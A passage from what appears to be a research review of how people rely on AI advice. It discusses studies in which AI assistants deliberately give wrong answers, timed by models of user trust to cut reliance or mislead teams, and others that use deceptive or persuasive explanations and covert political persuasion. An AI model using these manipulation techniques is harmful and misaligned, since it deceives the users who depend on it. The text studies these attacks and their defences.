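The behaviour model, fitted to data from 484 other people, had predicted 76.4%. The real effect was therefore 20 points above an even split, about three quarters of the predicted 26.4. Dezfouli and his co-authors suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also mention that the model may predict less well in situations unlike any in the original data.

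The same game gives some evidence of how much an accurate behaviour model adds. The researchers trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from its past rewards. This adversary made the algorithm choose the target 73% of the time, but it made the network fitted to human choices do so only 58% of the time. Training against the wrong kind of learner therefore lost most of the effect. The 58% comes from a simulation, though, and nobody tested the second adversary on people.

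The second game measured self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. Rare shapes made up 10% of the 350 shown. The adversary chose only the order of the shapes, without seeing how anyone responded. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who saw its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order (*p* < 0.001). The random-order group appears to have been the 770 earlier participants whose data trained the model, so some of the difference could come from recruiting people at different times.

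The third game most resembles a relationship with an adviser. In each of ten rounds, participants received 20 units and could invest some of them with a partner, who was actually the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. For example, if a participant invested 10 units, the adversary received 30, and returning 10 would leave both with 20.

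The behaviour model was built from data on 232 people whose partner repaid random amounts. People generally invested more after a generous repayment, so a selfish partner had a reason to be generous at first. One adversary was trained to earn as much as possible, and it learned to make large repayments early, cut them later and return nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than the random partner. A second adversary was trained to make both players' totals equal. With 155 participants, it produced a significantly smaller gap between the totals than either the random partner or the first adversary. The paper shows the earnings only in a chart.

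An AI adviser could in principle copy the selfish partner by giving good advice on small decisions and bad advice on a large one. To plan this, it would need to estimate how much the person trusts it at each point.

### Trust as a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is one way to make this estimate. It assumes a person is always in one of a few hidden states, such as low or high trust. The state determines how likely the person is to accept a recommendation, and it may change after each outcome. The table describes an invented person with two states.

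| | In low trust | In high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a recommendation | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of high trust on the next task if the AI was right | 20% | 95% |
| Chance of high trust on the next task if the AI was wrong | 10% | 70% |

Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that this person is in high trust, and the AI then makes a mistake. The model updates in three steps:

1. **Trust after the mistake.** The chance of high trust becomes 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. If the AI had been right, it would have been 65%.
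2. **Prediction for the next task.** The chance of acceptance is 0.46 × 90% + 0.54 × 40% = 63%, compared with 73% if the AI had been right.
3. **Correction after the decision.** If the person rejects the next recommendation, the chance that they were in high trust falls to (0.46 × 10%) ÷ 37% = 12%, where 37% is the overall chance of a rejection. If they accept it, the chance rises to 66%.

In this example, one rejection provides more information about the person's state than the AI's mistake did. The program can repeat the three steps after every task, and it can also simulate them for future tasks to compare the likely effects of different displays.

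Li and colleagues fitted their 2023 version of this model to decisions by 245 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person predicted 20 incomes with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and saw the correct answer after each prediction. The fitted model had three states, and the chance of moving between them depended on the task, the penalty for mistakes, and whether the person had accepted the previous recommendation. It predicted individual decisions, and how often the group accepted the AI's recommendations over time, better than logistic regression, a cost-benefit model and several others. Removing the outcome of the previous task worsened the predictions more than removing the facts of the current one, which supports the idea that people's reliance depends on their earlier experience with the AI.

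According to the fitted model, people in the highest state who accepted a recommendation were 15 percentage points less likely to stay there if it was wrong than if it was right. Strangely, people in the lowest state who accepted a recommendation were 19 points more likely to stay there if it was right than if it was wrong. This could be noise, because people in that state presumably accept little advice and so provide few examples.

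It may also mean that calling the hidden states "trust" overstates what they capture. Li and colleagues labelled them low, medium and high according to how often people in each state accepted advice, without asking participants how much they trusted the AI.

### Errors that people notice

If visible mistakes reduce later reliance, someone who wants people to ignore a useful AI can try to choose when it fails. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the timing matters. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to decide which of nine kinds of bird a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was normally right 96% of the time. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. After exclusions, 225 people remained.

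In the first 16 tasks, the researchers made the AI give five wrong answers. Some participants saw these on randomly chosen photographs. Others saw them on photographs where people tend to be sure of their own answer, which the researchers predicted from how much 179 earlier participants had agreed with one another. The last ten tasks were the same for everyone, and the AI was right on all of them.

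People who had seen errors on the easy photographs agreed with the AI less often in those last ten tasks (*p* = 0.031). The effect was small, with the placement of the errors accounting for about 2% of the variation between people. Their reported trust was also lower, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). It made no clear difference whether the AI's wrong answers were random or chosen to be as unlike the real bird as possible.

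This is probably because people recognise an error only if they know the answer. The procedure, as described, included no feedback, so someone who couldn't identify a gull couldn't tell that the AI had got it wrong. The comparison was also less extreme than it sounds, because people tend to be sure about half of the first 16 photographs, and about two or three of the five random errors would have fallen on those as well.

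The groups differed in how often their final answers matched the AI's, but not significantly in the switch fraction, so part of the effect could reflect a chance difference in how well they knew birds. Every participant also saw five errors, so the experiment compares two ways of placing those errors and doesn't show how much reliance fell overall.

Lu and colleagues then designed a program to time the errors automatically. It estimates a person's state with a hidden Markov model, looks two tasks ahead, and causes an error only if the predicted benefit of reducing reliance outweighs drawbacks such as a greater risk of discovery. They tested the program only on simulated people, who each did 20 tasks. One test used a model fitted to the bird experiment, and the other used two invented types of person.

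With the simulated people, the program did better than simple rules when the penalty for errors was moderate. Causing an error on every task worked about as well when the penalty was small, as did causing none when it was large. In the first simulation, the people and the program followed the same kind of hidden Markov model, so the program's assumptions about them were bound to be roughly correct. The human evidence therefore supports only the simpler idea of placing errors where people feel sure, which requires predicting their confidence but not modeling how their trust changes.

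The finding also helps defenders. Lu and colleagues recommend giving extra protection to the cases on which people are most confident, or using those cases as bait to detect tampering.

### An assistant that misled its team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested a planning program on 75 university students, who played 25 rounds of a trivia game in teams of three with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered a question alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed it. Each player then divided points among the three players and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever had the right answer. If a player gave 40% of their points to the assistant and it was wrong, the team lost those points.

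In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, unknown to the players, a program decided each round whether the assistant should answer correctly. A wrong answer could make the team lose points immediately, but it could also reduce the assistant's influence in later rounds, so the program used a model of trust to weigh the two effects.

The researchers built two such models. The first is a formula based on earlier psychological research, which counts the assistant's successes and failures:

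average trust = (1 + *a* × successes) ÷ (2 + *a* × successes + *b* × failures)

Here *a* and *b* measure how sensitive a person is to successes and failures, respectively. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, an assistant with eight successes and two failures has a trust of 9/14, or 64%. Another success would raise this to 67%, and another failure would lower it to 56%. The model applies the same formula to the human players and scales the results so that each person's trust adds up to 100%.

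The second model, a small neural network, predicts how players will divide their points from the round number, who is right in the current round, and how accurate each team member was in the previous five rounds. In the 2025 version of the paper, Musaffar and colleagues report that the network predicted the division of points best, and that the psychological model did worse than assuming everyone receives an equal share. But in the abstract of the 2026 version, they describe the psychological model as not far behind the network.

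Twelve teams faced the assistant that used the formula, and 13 faced the one that used the network. Teams facing the network scored significantly lower in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten (*p* < 0.01), while the drop for teams facing the formula was not significant (*p* = 0.12). The 2025 version shows the size of these drops only in charts. An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, gives them as 24% and 15%, which we should treat as approximate.

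It is unclear how much of this harm came from modelling trust, because the experiment didn't include an assistant that simply became less accurate. Players seem to have been right on a little over 40% of the questions, so the assistant was by far the best member of the team while it was honest. If a team gives it 30% of the points and the players are 42% accurate, the team scores 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 42% = 52% of the possible points. If the assistant's accuracy falls to 40% and nothing else changes, the team scores 41%, about a fifth less. An assistant that failed at random could therefore do similar harm.

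The program that used the network did more harm than the one that used the formula (*p* < 0.05), which suggests that a better behaviour model helps an attacker. But the two programs also had different goals and planning horizons, so the trust models may not explain the whole difference.

Players gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers during the network's attack, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the players reacted too late to avoid harm. The network needs the immediate feedback of a quiz to predict players' trust, so the researchers think the attack would be largely ineffective in most real settings.

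### Supporting or slowing people down

A designer can also use trust to decide when people need help. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, propose giving people reasons to accept a recommendation when their trust is low, and reasons to doubt it when their trust is high. An earlier method learns which type of support suits each person. Srinivasan and Thomason criticise it for assuming that a person's response to support stays the same, when past successes and failures could change it.

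Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, which was right on 71% of them. In another version of the science task, the AI overstated its confidence and was right on 64%. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

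Before testing any remedy, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether these ratings predicted reliance on the next problem. They looked only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. This is a correlation, and some doctors may be more inclined both to trust advice and to accept it, but it makes the ratings a plausible guide to when people need help.

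In the main experiments, each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. A rating of 4 or below triggered an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and a rating of 9 or 10 triggered one giving reasons the answer might be wrong. The table shows the range of improvements over people who saw no explanations, across the two science settings and the medical one.

| | Supporting explanations at low trust | Opposing explanations at high trust |
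|---|---|---|
| Main target | Underreliance fell by 13–31% | Overreliance fell by 10–23% |
| Underreliance + overreliance | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 38%" is the largest fall in the sum of underreliance and overreliance when trust was low. It doesn't mean that people made 38% fewer mistakes, and it doesn't apply to all 30 problems. It's unclear from the wording whether the figure is a percentage-point change or a relative one. Supporting explanations helped lay people using the overconfident AI the most, so the 38% probably describes them and not the doctors.

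Adding the underreliance and overreliance rates gives too much weight to the rarer type of mistake. Suppose people disagree with an AI on 100 problems and the AI is right on 70. Cutting underreliance by 10 percentage points prevents seven mistakes, while cutting overreliance by 10 points prevents three, but both reduce the sum by the same amount. The accuracy figures are therefore a better guide to the practical benefit.

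Showing explanations all the time worked less well. In the medical task, constant supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate. GPT-4o wrote these explanations under instructions to argue convincingly for the given answer whether or not it believed it, so wrong recommendations also came with persuasive arguments. Doctors with moderate or high trust may not have needed more persuasion.

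The researchers also tried delays without explanations on the science task. When people's trust in the AI was high, making them wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the researchers displayed a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, which had little effect. The message was false, since the AI did no extra thinking.

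People who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, while people without one did not. Since the pause was also successful, some of the benefit attributed to the explanations may have come from the extra time. A group that waited just as long without an explanation would have separated the two effects.

Another problem with comparing only moments of low or high trust is that the explanations could change people's later ratings, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from different kinds of people than those in another. A few distrustful participants can also account for many of the low-trust moments. Srinivasan and Thomason found similar trends when they averaged results by person, but most of the groups had fewer than ten people with enough relevant cases. The findings are promising, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

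A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which supplied its own arguments. Each group had 30 lay people. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. Accuracy at those moments rose from 58% to 68%.

All of these programs relied on asking people how much they trusted the AI. Asking did not noticeably change behaviour, but few people would want to answer the same question after every case at work. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from records of each session, using measures such as the AI's recent accuracy. Estimates from the best of five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. They did not try a hidden Markov model, which also uses whether the person accepted or rejected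 each piece of advice. Such a model might do better, but it would estimate people's tendency to accept advice, which could differ from the trust they report.

The experiments needed only a trust rating and two cut-offs, not a fitted behaviour model. A designer with other aims could use the same rating to find when people are easiest to mislead. Srinivasan and Thomason condemn that use and recommend telling people that the AI is tracking their trust.

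### Correct decisions now or better judgement later

People also learn about the task itself, and helping them decide correctly today can prevent them from learning. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this conflict mathematically. In its model, an algorithm picks which facts a person sees about each case, and the person makes a numerical prediction. The algorithm has the correct weight for each fact, while the person may give it the wrong weight.

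If *a* is the true weight of a fact and *h* is the weight the person gives it, the fact adds one of two amounts to the average squared error of the prediction:

- *a*² if the algorithm hides it, because the person misses real information
- (*a* − *h*)² if the algorithm shows it, because the person misreads it

For a single decision, the algorithm should show a fact only if the second number is smaller. Noti and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can use three medical tests.

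| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so badly that showing it increases the total error. The best choice for one patient is to show only tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.2525.

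Now suppose the doctor learns the true weight of a test after using it once. If the algorithm always shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later patient. If it always hides test 1, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later patient, because the doctor never learns to use test 1, the best test. Hiding test 1 gives a lower total error over two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525), but showing it gives a lower total over three (0.2525 against 0.2725).

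The best policy depends on how much the designer values the future. If each patient counts for a fraction δ as much as the one before, and the series never ends, showing all three tests is better when:

0.2525 < 0.0925 + 0.09 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This is true when δ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that the algorithm chooses more informative facts when it is more patient or when the person learns faster. They also prove that the algorithm can do as well as possible by showing the same set of facts every time, so it never needs a gradual course of lessons. This is surprising, since human teachers usually start with easy material. The result follows partly from the assumption that the person learns about each fact separately, and only by seeing it.

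Most of the analysis also assumes that the algorithm has the true weights, the person's initial beliefs and their learning speed. No real designer knows all of this, and the researchers did not test the model on people. The method also allows early errors in order to improve later accuracy. In the example, the first patient gets a worse decision so that the doctor can learn, and does not benefit from that learning. This might be acceptable for a routine blood test but much less so for a dangerous operation.

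Noti and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that hides an informative test is simplifying the problem or manipulating the doctor. The algorithm does the same thing in both cases, so their mathematics can't be used to tell them apart. A doctor who knew about the hidden test could at least decide to learn to use it.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied the same conflict with real participants in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. "Offline" means that the programs learned from records of earlier sessions instead of experimenting on people during use. For each task, the programs chose what kind of support to give, such as a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone or nothing. The choice took into account each person's "need for cognition", which is roughly how much someone enjoys thinking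 hard. Some programs were trained to make decisions more accurate, and others to teach people about the task.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made more accurate decisions with the programs designed to improve accuracy than with any other kind of support. The programs designed to improve learning did so only some of the time. One likely reason is that a decision can be checked immediately, while learning shows up later and in smaller amounts. Noti and colleagues' algorithm avoids this difficulty because it already has the person's beliefs as input.

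A company that records its staff's accuracy only when they use the AI would not notice if they had stopped learning. To find out, it would have to give them some cases without the AI and compare their answers with those from before they started using it.

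## Over-reliance on explanations written by language models

A designer may not need a behaviour model to influence people, because a language model can write a fluent explanation supporting any answer, right or wrong, without data on how people respond to AI advice. If such explanations already make people accept most recommendations, fitting a behaviour model may add little.

### Ordinary explanations

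In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants saw photographs of each car, its specifications, and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the cars so that the verdict was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a short explanation written by the model.

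The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.16, raising accuracy from about 62% to 65%. The table shows where the gain came from.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Only the first increase was significant, but the two did not differ significantly from each other, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. As with inflated confidence, following a mostly accurate AI more often was enough to raise accuracy, here by about 3 percentage points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3). Participants would also have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

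Half of the participants, some with explanations and some without, also saw the advice "decomposed" into one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. The extra verdicts raised overreliance from 58% to 64%. People accepted the advice more readily when the two verdicts agreed, but conflicts, which might have warned them to be careful, didn't change their decisions. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants couldn't know that, and their mistake was reasonable because agreement between two sources is normally a good sign.

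Explanations seem to help people catch errors when the reasoning is easy to check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, along with answers from an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI's 60%. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%).

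The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy over seeing the answer alone, and people who saw them corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. In a separate study, 27 people solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed at 49% when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

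A reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but may find it harder to match a description of shapes to a pattern. This fits the earlier idea that explanations reduce overreliance only if they make an answer easier to check. The LSAT result needs to be replicated because each group had only 20 people. Even with explanations, participants missed more than half of the AI's errors.

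### Evaluators, doctors and lay people

People with relevant experience can also make worse decisions when a recommendation comes with reasons. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, according to the working paper. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

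According to the consultancy Okoone's summary of the main results, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations, with or without a rationale, agreed with it about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those who never saw them. Recommendations alone brought decisions closer to the judgement of four experts, but adding a rationale removed that improvement. Evaluators who read rationales were more willing to reject proposals, so they let through fewer weak ones but also turned down more that the experts wanted to keep.

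If overall agreement stayed at 75% while agreement with rejections rose, agreement with recommendations to pass must have fallen. An explanation can therefore change which mistakes people make without changing how often they follow the AI, and a company that tracked only the agreement rate would miss this. The benchmark was also a matter of opinion, since nobody knows which early proposals would have succeeded. Lane and colleagues warn that rationales may lead evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, and the judgment of four experts is perhaps least reliable for such ideas.

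Medical training seems to give better protection against over-reliance on explanations. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared how 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with several kinds of AI help. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than its answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, the explanations reduced their accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the answer alone.

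If those figures are percentage-point changes from unaided accuracy, the explanations would help lay people overall only if the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This may be because a vague explanation contains little that a reader could recognise as false.

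Doctors' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7% with an explanation, but the difference was not significant. The explanations did bring doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. Accounts of the study differ slightly on how well doctors resisted wrong advice. MIT IMES writes that it did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an effect that shrinks sharply with training but does not disappear. The title of another study of doctors, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), reports both outcomes, so medical training does not always prevent over-reliance.

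### Explanations written for false answers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that, unlike those above, were meant to mislead. In the study, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model. The verdicts were sometimes true and sometimes false.

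The paper illustrates the danger with the false claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. A language model can argue for this claim by naming two processes that manufacturers use and asserting that they release large amounts of greenhouse gas. A reader who looks up the processes will find that they exist, which may make the false statement about emissions more believable.

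The table shows how deceptive feedback changed belief, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when the verdict had an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Explanations clearly strengthened the deception, but most of the harm came from people believing an AI's wrong answer. For both kinds of headline, a wrong verdict without an explanation accounts for about 70% of the total (0.71 of 1.03, and 1.72 of 2.44).

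Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the effects in the table.

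An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be right whenever the explanation is true. When the AI endorsed a false headline, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. When the AI rejected a true headline, validity made no significant difference. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to spot errors.

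An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a driving route from a map that showed how long each route would take. An AI then recommended a route that was usually longer, as if a shop owner had paid to bring traffic past the shop. People could then change their choice. The table shows how often each kind of message persuaded them.

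| What the AI presented | Times people switched |
|---|---|
| A long, accurate text about route planning in general | More than 43% |
| A comparison with slower routes only | More than 43% |
| General formulas for distance and speed | 15% |
| Flattery | 18% |
| A plain table ranking the routes by speed, without an explanation | 10.7% |

The paper emphasises that 88% of participants changed their minds at least once, but that figure depends heavily on how many chances they had. If each recommendation had a 30% chance of success, six recommendations would persuade 88% of people at least once. The success rate of each message is more informative. The plain table persuaded people least often, but it made the fastest route obvious, so its low success rate can't be attributed only to the lack of explanations. Some people may also have assumed that the AI knew about traffic or roadworks, in which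 case switching to a slower-looking route was not foolish.

### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, treat persuasive explanations as a security problem. They imagine an attacker who can't change an AI's answer but can change how the AI explains it. To measure the attacker's success, they ask people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trust an answer, and calculate a trust miscalibration gap:

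gap = average trust in a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation − average trust in a correct answer with an honest explanation

Suppose three people rate a wrong answer to a medical question at 5, 6 and 4, and three others rate the correct answer at 5, 4 and 4. The averages are 5.0 and 4.3, so the gap is +0.7 and people trust the wrong answer more. If the wrong answer had received 3, 4 and 2, its average would be 3.0 and the gap −1.3. A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as correct ones, although the name, slightly confusingly, makes it sound harmless. A large negative gap is the best result for users.

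In the experiment, 205 people each rated answers to 40 exam-style questions. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong, and a language model wrote all the explanations. In about 65% of cases, people reported basing their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for correct ones (4.59).

That is the paper's main finding, but it makes people look more gullible than they were. When they relied on their own knowledge, the average rating was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. A regression on ratings of all kinds puts correct answers about 0.37 points ahead. Sorting the ratings by reason probably exaggerates the contrast, because people who recognise an error are likely to credit their own knowledge, which removes many of the detected errors from the group that relied on the explanation.

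The gap depended strongly on the difficulty and subject of the question.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
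| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

People were good at doubting wrong answers to easy questions, which they could often work out themselves. On hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. The positive gaps in medicine and business are worrying because people often can't check the advice they seek on these subjects.

The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing. Citations and statistics generally raised trust, and in most subjects a neutral tone worked better than flattery or emotional language. The best combination of features had a gap of +0.91, but this is likely to be an overestimate because it is the highest of 126 noisy averages, each based on only about 49 ratings of wrong answers. The findings about citations and tone are more reliable because they are based on many more ratings.

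Younger people and those with less formal education were worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for the small group aged 65 and over. It was −0.19 for people without a degree and −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. These are correlations, and they may reflect other differences between the groups, such as how each group joined the study.

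Fan and colleagues also count people who strongly trusted AI at the start among the most vulnerable. Their average trust in wrong answers was indeed the highest of any such group, at 4.61. But their average trust in correct answers was 5.78, so their gap (wrong minus correct) was −1.17. By the paper's own measure, they were better than most at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

Age had a different effect in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, by Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), where the tone of explanations influenced older people's decisions more than younger people's. The researchers varied only the tone, for example formal or humorous, while people rated films, took positions on controversial topics or predicted reoffending. The two findings are compatible, because someone can be sensitive to tone and still be good at recognising a wrong answer.

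A more serious limitation is that Fan and colleagues mainly measured stated trust. Participants never gave a final answer, so we can't tell how often they would have accepted a wrong one. Stated trust may not predict this, since people in Yang and colleagues' recidivism task trusted an AI more without significantly changing their decisions. Fan and colleagues' experiment also had no group that saw wrong answers without persuasive explanations, so the gap combines the trust lost because an answer is wrong with any trust that the explanation restores.

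### Covert and open political persuasion

In all these experiments, people had agreed to judge something and the AI's message was on the screen in front of them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they assigned the participants at random to three groups for another eight weeks:

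- One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point change was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

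Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic discussions. To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who received one. The result is about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

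The covert arguments were also weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that some of the influence had faded for the others.

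Hiding the chatbot's aim brought little advantage. People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. The open chatbot changed many more people's minds, although its users recognised its aim far more clearly. People can therefore find an AI's arguments convincing even when they know it is arguing for one side.

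Political opinions that people have held for years and share with their friends are probably harder to change than judgements about a used car or a skin condition. But this may not be true of political opinions in general. The open conversation changed political opinion a lot, and the covert effect did not vary with how strong people's opinions were at the start. The researchers had also chosen basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it.

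A more important difference is that software advising a loan officer can show an explanation with every application, beside the question the officer has to answer. The explanation needs to influence only a decision made within the next few seconds, and the officer may know nothing else about the applicant. A covert chatbot has to wait for a suitable conversation and persuade the user in a sentence or two, and the effect then has to last. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general chatbot would have difficulty shifting political opinion covertly, but weak evidence about explanations in decision software. It also tested a deliberately restrained instruction, so a company willing to risk detection might have a larger effect.

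### Protections and their costs

One common protection is to make people decide before they see the advice. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own assessment, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with three "cognitive forcing" designs that limited access to the AI's recommendations to make people think for themselves. The designs significantly reduced overreliance in decisions about healthy food. But people found them more mentally demanding and might avoid a system that worked this way.

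Deciding first can also increase underreliance, because people tend to keep their first answer even when it is bad. Cohen and colleagues had 27 participants answer each visual puzzle alone before seeing the AI's answer. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but participants reached only 50% accuracy after seeing its answer. Each additional point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by 42%. Deciding first is most useful when people are nearly as accurate as the AI, and harmful when they are much less accurate.

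Another approach is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see inaccurate AI predictions and 134 to a version that withheld them. Clinicians who saw the inaccurate predictions made less accurate decisions than when they worked alone. Withholding the predictions raised accuracy to 55%, which recovered part of the loss.

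But clinicians also missed more cases that needed treatment when the system withheld its predictions. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The approach also needs a system that can detect its own likely errors, and a real system would sometimes withhold correct advice.

Showing probabilities instead of reasons has mixed results. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations, although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people who saw explanations. If readers can check the reasoning, removing it takes away their best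 way to find mistakes.

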